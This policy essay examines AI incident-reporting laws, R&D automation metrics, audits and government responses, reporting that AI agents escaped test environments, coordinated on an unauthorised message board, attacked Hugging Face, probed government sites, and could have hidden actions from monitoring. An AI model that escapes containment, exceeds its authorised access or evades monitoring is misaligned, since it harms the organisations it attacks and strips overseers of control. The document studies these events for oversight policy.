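The number of reports a government receives is roughly the amount of AI use times the incident rate per use times the share of incidents that people report. If use triples while the incident rate falls by a third, the number of reports doubles although AI has become safer. The number also doubles if developers begin to report 10% of incidents instead of 5%. Rapid adoption and new reporting laws could therefore produce a steep rise in reports whichever scenario holds.

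Drug safety shows how large the unreported share can be. Doctors and patients have sent regulators reports of suspected side effects for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 100 reports would mean nearly 1,700 reactions. If 88% went unreported, 100 reports would mean about 830.

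Reporting can still work well. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. Officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The condition is rare, it appeared soon after vaccination, and trials before approval had produced a few cases, so people knew what to look for.

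The painkiller Vioxx caused much more harm, but the reports were not enough to settle whether the drug was to blame. Many patients who took it were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any one heart attack. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than five years after US approval, because its own trial had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes in patients on the drug as in those on a placebo. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

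AI incident reports should have the same strengths and weaknesses. An AI agent breaking into a company's server is like the bowel condition, because the event is unusual and its cause can be traced. A rise in ordinary fraud or a slow loss of jobs is more like the heart attacks, and detecting either would require comparing people or firms that use AI with similar ones that do not.

Even an unusual incident may fit both scenarios, since both camps expect AI agents to cause accidents. The details of incidents separate the scenarios better than the number of incidents does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep AI under control with familiar methods, such as monitoring and limits on access. Suppose a government thinks that, even after competent firms have applied these methods, they have a 40% chance of failing repeatedly if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is gradual. Reports of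 repeated failure would then raise a 30% probability of fast progress to 63%. To recognize such failures, the government would need more than the short plain statement, because it would have to know which safeguards the developer had in place and whether the repair lasted.

### Near misses and news stories

A near miss can teach the same lesson as a disaster, and near misses are much more common. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood its approach instructions and barely cleared a hill in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA's. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood the same instructions and its airliner hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. Two years after the crash, the US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation, which NASA runs and which accepts reports of errors that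 hurt nobody.

News stories rarely supply this kind of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that databases built from news are selective, and journalists are more likely to write about a strange incident than a common one. A type of harm could therefore become more frequent while getting less coverage. Near misses inside a company are the least visible, since often only the developer's staff know about them.

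### What the laws require

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, because the law makes developers produce evidence for later policies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

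SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident of certain kinds;
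- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the last of these can cover a near miss, and only if the developer catches a model that is evading the developer's monitoring.

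New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four events. So does Illinois Senate Bill 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states would therefore miss the same incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers more, since its "serious incidents" include serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report such incidents without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

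| | In force | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
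| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

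All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, highlights New York's 72-hour limit as a marked departure from California's 15 days. When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. California's starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still unsure whether an event qualifies can argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York's starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

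Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to report incidents to California, but the state can fine only companies whose yearly revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. New York's penalties have the same limit. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million in California, compared with a maximum of $600 million in Europe. Only a state's Attorney General can seek the state penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the starting date for Illinois and notes that some duties there, including audits, begin a year later.

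New York requires large developers to register with the office that will receive their reports, renew the registration every two years and share the office's operating expenses. The Illinois bill also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, while SB 53 has no such charge. Charging developers gives New York one less excuse for not having staff to read the reports, but it also lets those companies see the regulator's budget.

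SB 53 provides a partial remedy when developers classify an incident as unreportable. It forbids them to retaliate against "covered employees" who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. In this part of the law, theft of model weights counts as a critical incident even if it damages only property. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and send them monthly updates on the investigation. But covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

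### What had come out by December 2026

SB 53 had applied for nearly a year by December 2026, but the public could not tell how many incidents developers had reported under it. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services has to send the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated summaries, starting from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due from January 2028, and the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, which predates the version the governor signed, sets January 2029. A penalty under SB 53 would be easier to notice, since the Attorney General has to seek it in court.

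An anonymous total will be hard to interpret. If California reports that it reviewed no critical incidents in 2026, there may have been none, developers may have missed them, or developers may have decided that what happened didn't meet the definition. The third explanation is plausible because the best-known incidents of the year probably didn't meet it. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models got out of their test environments and into the systems of three other organisations. Much of what the public knows about these events comes from accounts that companies chose to publish.

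On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings, and how to require outside evaluators and independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has also asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

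Monitoring would help a developer detect incidents, but the company could keep them to itself unless a wider definition obliged it to report them. A wider definition on its own would bring in few reports from a company that was not looking for incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors also say that California needs to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Their judgement is well informed but not disinterested, since one member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

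### The Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia shows roughly how long each step takes. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI systems gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October.

These dates imply that detection took 32 to 91 days and that notification took another 10 to 40. A reporting deadline affects only the second delay. California's 15-day limit might have brought the warning forward by as much as 25 days, or not at all if OpenAI found out at the end of August. A 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 7 to 37 days. But even with an immediate report, the government would have learned of the access a month or more after it happened.

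The American deadlines would probably not have applied. Under the state definitions, access to a portal counts as a critical safety incident only if it led to injury or to harm on a catastrophic scale, or involved serious deception of the developer. A report to California might not have reached the Australian government either. SB 53 lets the state share reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the US federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments. The organisation whose system was entered needs the information most urgently, because it can change passwords and check what was taken, but none of the three state laws requires the developer to notify it.

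The delay from access to notification was between 72 and 101 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every four months, the delay was more than half the doubling time, so the models in use had probably improved by the time the government heard about the incident. Parliament held its hearing a month after that. The delay would be tolerable in a gradual scenario, where the same weakness is likely to still be worth fixing next year, but in a fast scenario it would use up much of the time available for a response.

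The incident is weak evidence about which scenario Australia is in, because a badly confined agent could enter a poorly secured portal in either. It is much more useful as a warning about security.

### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

The speed of AI research is likely to provide the best evidence of which scenario holds, because the two camps disagree so sharply about how much AI will accelerate it. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so the first signs of acceleration would appear in their spending, their computing clusters and their staff's daily work, none of which outsiders can easily see.

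Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following this. They distinguish how much of the research AI does from what happens as a result. One possible result is faster progress. Another is a wider "oversight gap", their term for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight that people actually achieve. AI might widen the gap by producing more code than anyone can review, or narrow it by leaving detailed logs and helping people check them. Six of the metrics give an idea of the range:

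| Metric | What a company would measure | A reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Models' scores on tasks such as coding and replicating papers | Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in computation needed to reach a fixed score | People can also find better methods without AI |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | People can misjudge their productivity |
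| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies have not settled what counts |
| Distribution of compute | The share of computation that goes to each research activity | Companies need a way to classify it |
| Capital share | Computation as a percentage of research spending | It also rises when a company buys more chips for other reasons |

An experiment supports the caution about surveys. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are much better, but that does not make people better judges of their own speed.

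Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because a change in one, such as capital share, can have several explanations. Suppose a developer spends $800 million on computation and $200 million on researchers, a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on computation and keeps the same researchers, the share rises to 89%. That rise could come from AI agents running thousands of experiments or from one enormous training run designed entirely by people. The distribution of compute helps to distinguish the two, because automation should shift computation towards running models inside the company. If efficiency also improved faster than before, the evidence that AI was automating research would be much stronger.

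The metrics could also show whether safety work keeps pace with capabilities work. AI may speed up capabilities work more, partly because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. A company can compare the productivity gains of its safety teams and its other teams, and count the defects in AI-written code and analyses at different levels of human review. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if those defects increased while AI took part in more high-stakes decisions.

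In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over at least half of the working time to double the pace this way. The calculation is crude. The limit could be higher because researchers can move to other work when Claude takes over a task, and Claude may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried. A shortage of computation or the need to check results would lower it, and Anthropic's "leads" may not correspond to hours. Still,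 the calculation shows how automation can grow very fast for months while the pace hardly changes.

A government should therefore look at both numbers. Suppose it judges that, within a year of AI leading half of the research, a sustained doubling of pace has a 50% chance of appearing under fast progress and a 10% chance under gradual progress. Seeing the doubling would raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to 68%, and not seeing it would lower it to 19%. With these invented figures, the doubling is stronger evidence than the benchmark result in the earlier example, because Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a rising share of automated work much more easily than a sustained doubling of pace. But confirming that the doubling is sustained would take months of data, and in a fast scenario a government would most want to use those months to act.

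Self-rating is another reason to doubt the figure, and the direction of any bias is unclear. A high figure could impress customers and recruits but alarm regulators. Claude may also misjudge which parts of a project mattered. Other developers could not check the figure, and if they published their own, they might define "leads" differently.

### Filtered disclosure

SB 53 mostly relies on disclosure that the developer filters. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless it was reasonable at the time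 and made in good faith.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a report on automated research. But the summary covers risk, so a company whose research had doubled in speed would have to report the speedup only if it was part of such an assessment. Ziosi and her co-authors list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address.

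Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four of the metrics, namely AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and capital share. They think this might take the form of industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets. Totals would be poorly suited to the danger that both camps discussed in their joint essay, a secret intelligence explosion at one company. If one of five equally large developers doubled its pace and the other four didn't change, the industry-wide figure would rise by only 20%, so an official would need each company's figures.

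Filtered disclosures are more informative when companies must make them on a fixed schedule. When publication is voluntary, a company that says nothing about automation may be hiding a high figure or may never have measured it. If every large developer had to report the same figure every quarter, a missing one would be suspicious. The reported figures could still be wrong, so auditors would need to check them.

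### Independent audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because much of the relevant detail is confidential for good reasons and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret it. They propose that independent experts get secure access to non-public information, check a company's safety and security claims, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. This would include access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computation, and staff interviews, so an auditor could verify several of the metrics for automated research.

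They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives auditors more access and covers risks across the whole organisation. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. So the audits available in 2026 could catch carelessness, exaggeration and weak internal controls, but they could not assure a government that a developer was not deliberately concealing an intelligence explosion.

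In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must from 2028 hire a third party with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

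The auditor checks compliance with the law's transparency section, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The audit would still be useful evidence for a court or legislator, because the report must describe material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. They would learn much less from it about how fast the company's research was moving.

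Annual audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If capabilities doubled every four months, a model could improve eightfold between two annual audits. They recommend automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

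An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a motive to please it. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess, or might assess, AI companies, so they have expertise but also an interest in the market's growth. They acknowledge that there are too few auditors and that rapid growth could turn audits into box-ticking.

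### Total research transparency

A more radical proposal is total research transparency, under which a developer would open all of its AI research to outsiders, including its methods and experimental results. The company could no longer choose what to disclose, and hiding an acceleration would be much harder, since thousands of researchers could see improvements as they arrived and test whether they worked. Outsiders could estimate the pace of progress directly from the research instead of trusting an index.

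Open research is also the hardest of these measures to defend in every scenario. If progress is gradual, it would spread useful methods and weaken the largest companies, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as benefits. If progress is fast, it would give any state or company with enough computation the methods for building dangerous systems, and the rival developers who learned most from it might speed up. As with the release of open-weight models, the merits of the policy therefore depend on which scenario holds, and that is what the evidence is supposed to identify. Giving access only to a government agency or an auditor would remove much of this danger, but it would also exclude most of the outside researchers who made the proposal attractive.

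A developer could publish the share of its computation that goes to running its own models for research, or the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score, without explaining how it achieved either. Third parties can already estimate the distribution of compute and the number of researchers from public sources, according to Chan and colleagues, so publishing these numbers would give competitors less new information than publishing the research. Competitors would still learn something about how far ahead the developer was. In California, a developer could send the more sensitive figures to the Office of Emergency Services with its quarterly summaries, through a confidential channel the law already provides.

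## Whether information leads to action

The fifth premise of the argument for information-generating policies is that someone can and will act on the evidence. That person needs authority over the companies concerned, enough capable staff to use it, and the will to accept the resulting expense and conflict. If any of these is missing, reports accumulate without leading to action. In the invented example of light and strict rules, a warning had no value unless someone acted on it.

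In 2009, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, when he confessed to an enormous fraud. The agency had the legal power to stop him and opened inquiries, but its staff never checked his supposed trades with an independent third party, a step that would have exposed him.

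### Power, agreement and time

Evidence can fail to lead to action because nobody has the power to act on it, because the people with power disagree about what it means, or because it comes too late. More evidence may settle a disagreement, but it doesn't give an agency the legal powers it lacks, and waiting for more evidence delays action further.

Tobacco is a classic case of a regulator lacking the legal authority to act on information. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, 32 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and cancer. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that authority, and Congress granted it only in 2009.

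Frontier AI was in a similar position in the United States in 2026. In a May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They wrote that even measures both sides want, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, had not yet led to "concrete federal action". They blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Their preferred policy, resilience, suffers most from this because Congress has to fund it and many agencies have to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a handful of companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act.

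If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, alarming evidence may well lead to action, but the action may be worse, in their view, than the measures it replaces. Such overreaction is also a failure to follow through on the evidence. They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version.

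Political opposition can also stop the information policies themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

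Disagreement about what the evidence means is harder to see from outside, because each side can claim to be following it. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were so far apart that an official could have cited one of them to support almost any policy. People can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which results would change their minds, but the two camps in the scenario debate had not published such an agreement.

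### Late evidence

Winter and Bullock assume that the means of regulating AI will take longer to build than a clear warning would allow. The EU's AI Act, for example, took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. If a regulator already existed and took 90 days to respond, the length would double less than once in that time.

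The lead-time argument therefore applies to hiring at least as much as to collecting evidence. A government that passed a reporting law but delayed hiring would still respond late, even with the evidence on time. Bullock points out that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

The "evidence dilemma" that Ziosi hopes SB 53 will ease also appears in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report (January 2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They note that new capabilities can appear suddenly, and that early warning systems and rules that require protections once specific evidence appears could ease the dilemma. Both measures help only with dangers that give some sign before they do serious harm.

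Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that even early signs of danger would move people to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AI. He thought experts would keep disagreeing and individuals would keep taking their cue from the calm of the people around them.

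Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often respond to growing danger without an alarm. She added that research or public statements can also make concern respectable. Later events support her on this point. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control. Alarm was no longer embarrassing, yet Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Institutions therefore seem to have been a bigger obstacle than the shyness Yudkowsky described.

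Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022) that governments probably would not respond adequately to a warning shot from AI, meaning a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a worse one is possible. His example was the Covid pandemic, which killed millions of people. Governments still did not ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. A ban should have been easier than restraining AI, because governments fund much of the research and few businesses depend on it. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered restrictions on federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, but this was far short of an international ban.

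Other warnings have led to action quickly. In 1962, news of the birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide revived a stalled drug bill in the US Senate, and President Kennedy signed it within three months. In September 2008, a commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Five weeks later, a new law required railways to install automatic braking systems that could have prevented the collision. Both proposals had been written before the disasters. Legislators tend to pass whatever bill is ready after a disaster, so it matters what they have drafted beforehand, and the bill may not address the problem that prompted it. The best-known provision of the 1962 law required companies to prove that drugs were effective, but the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

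### Influence without enforcement

The automatic braking rule was an old idea of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes. It cannot make anyone adopt them, but by its own count, recipients have acted favourably on over 80% of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967.

The rate somewhat overstates the NTSB's influence, because the NTSB decides which responses count as favourable and may not recommend measures that nobody would accept. It also doesn't reflect long delays. The NTSB began to call for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969, and the railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By the NTSB's count, more than 300 people died meanwhile in accidents that the system would have prevented.

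Still, few advisory bodies have a comparable record, and the way the NTSB works helps explain it. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and examine the wreckage, so its account of a cause is hard to dispute. It addresses each recommendation to a named recipient. The Secretary of Transportation must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Secretary's department includes the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft, so the NTSB can do without enforcement powers of its own. No federal agency has equivalent powers over AI developers, so an AI safety board with the same staff and methods would probably do worse.

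Disclosure laws test the objection more directly, because they often rely on the public to enforce them. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress required American factories to report their yearly releases of toxic chemicals, and the government published the first figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases across the country fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

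Some of that fall was not real, because factories stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such thresholds could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The inventory did not cause all of the real decline, because other environmental laws became stricter in the same years. The comparison between firms is better evidence than the national total, because competitors in one industry faced much the same laws.

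The evidence for restaurant hygiene grades has held up less well. From 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reworked the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The state's largest salmonella outbreak had struck southern California shortly before the grades began, so admissions there were bound to fall afterwards, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. Restaurants may have become cleaner, but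 little evidence remains that the grades reduced hospital admissions.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure normally fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it well, and these conditions rarely hold together. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure anyway because it is cheap and offends few people. Evidence on reading supports their argument. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement.

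The pollution figures worked because investors, reporters and local campaigners could compare factories' numbers and hurt a company that compared badly, and because managers knew how to bring the numbers down. A software shopper faces a long licence agreement that is hard to compare with others, and can do little about it except go without the software. A developer's safety framework is closer in form to the licence agreement, but it may lead to action even if only one prosecutor reads it.

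### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The main case against OpenAI is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in November. He alleges that OpenAI deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on its public products, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. No court has yet ruled on the complaint.

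OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and the safety group Redwood Research published independent findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

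OpenAI then searched its records for similar events. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders found some incidents too. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

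Bonta's office then obtained a larger number from OpenAI, which said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 cases public, about a third of the total, according to a summary of NBC's reporting in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

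Reporting laws seem to have contributed little to this. The victim noticed the attack, the company and the researchers it invited explained much of it, and a prosecutor obtained the total. Bonta's power to investigate helped to produce the evidence, which partly reverses the usual argument that evidence comes first and somebody with power then acts on it.

The incident also shows that one set of facts can support several policies. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He wants a court to order better practices. But he also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that fast progress will lead to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Their view suggests slowing down. President Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. Both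 camps in the scenario debate could see the attack as consistent with the future they expect.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training of its models in the weeks after the attack, and it paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) presents the second pause as a decision made hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But by OpenAI's own timetable, reported in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at about 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI therefore seems to have paused training because of what its staff saw, before it told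 the public.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired, and it also barred the training systems from the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone realised that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI warned them. The warning led to action almost as advocates of disclosure hope, because the programmers could fix the flaw themselves and had good reason to.

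Around the same time, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a launch is a larger sacrifice than an 11-day pause, but OpenAI chose when each measure began and ended and what it covered. METR and Redwood said in October that their pilot review had found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

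### What governments did

The responses differ a good deal in whether anyone could enforce them.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Binding? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Summer and September | No | OpenAI set the terms |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | No | OpenAI could reverse it |
| Senators' questions to OpenAI | September | No, without a subpoena | Requests for details of the breach |
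| White House accord | 29 September | No | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits |
| Federal Trade Commission demands | October | Yes | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Only if a court grants an order | Changes in practice, penalties and surrender of profits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Only if Congress passes it | Federal power to order a shutdown |

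The White House acted least on the evidence. In September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president and, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". But the two presidents agreed to share information on AI dangers. CFG had suggested that serious international cooperation might become possible only after incidents bad enough to force it, and the agreement is at most a small step toward that. Days later Trump and six technology companies signed their voluntary accord.

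The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September and called its leaders' decisions "reckless", as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). Lawmakers from both parties sent the company separate questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill was still in committee in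 late November.

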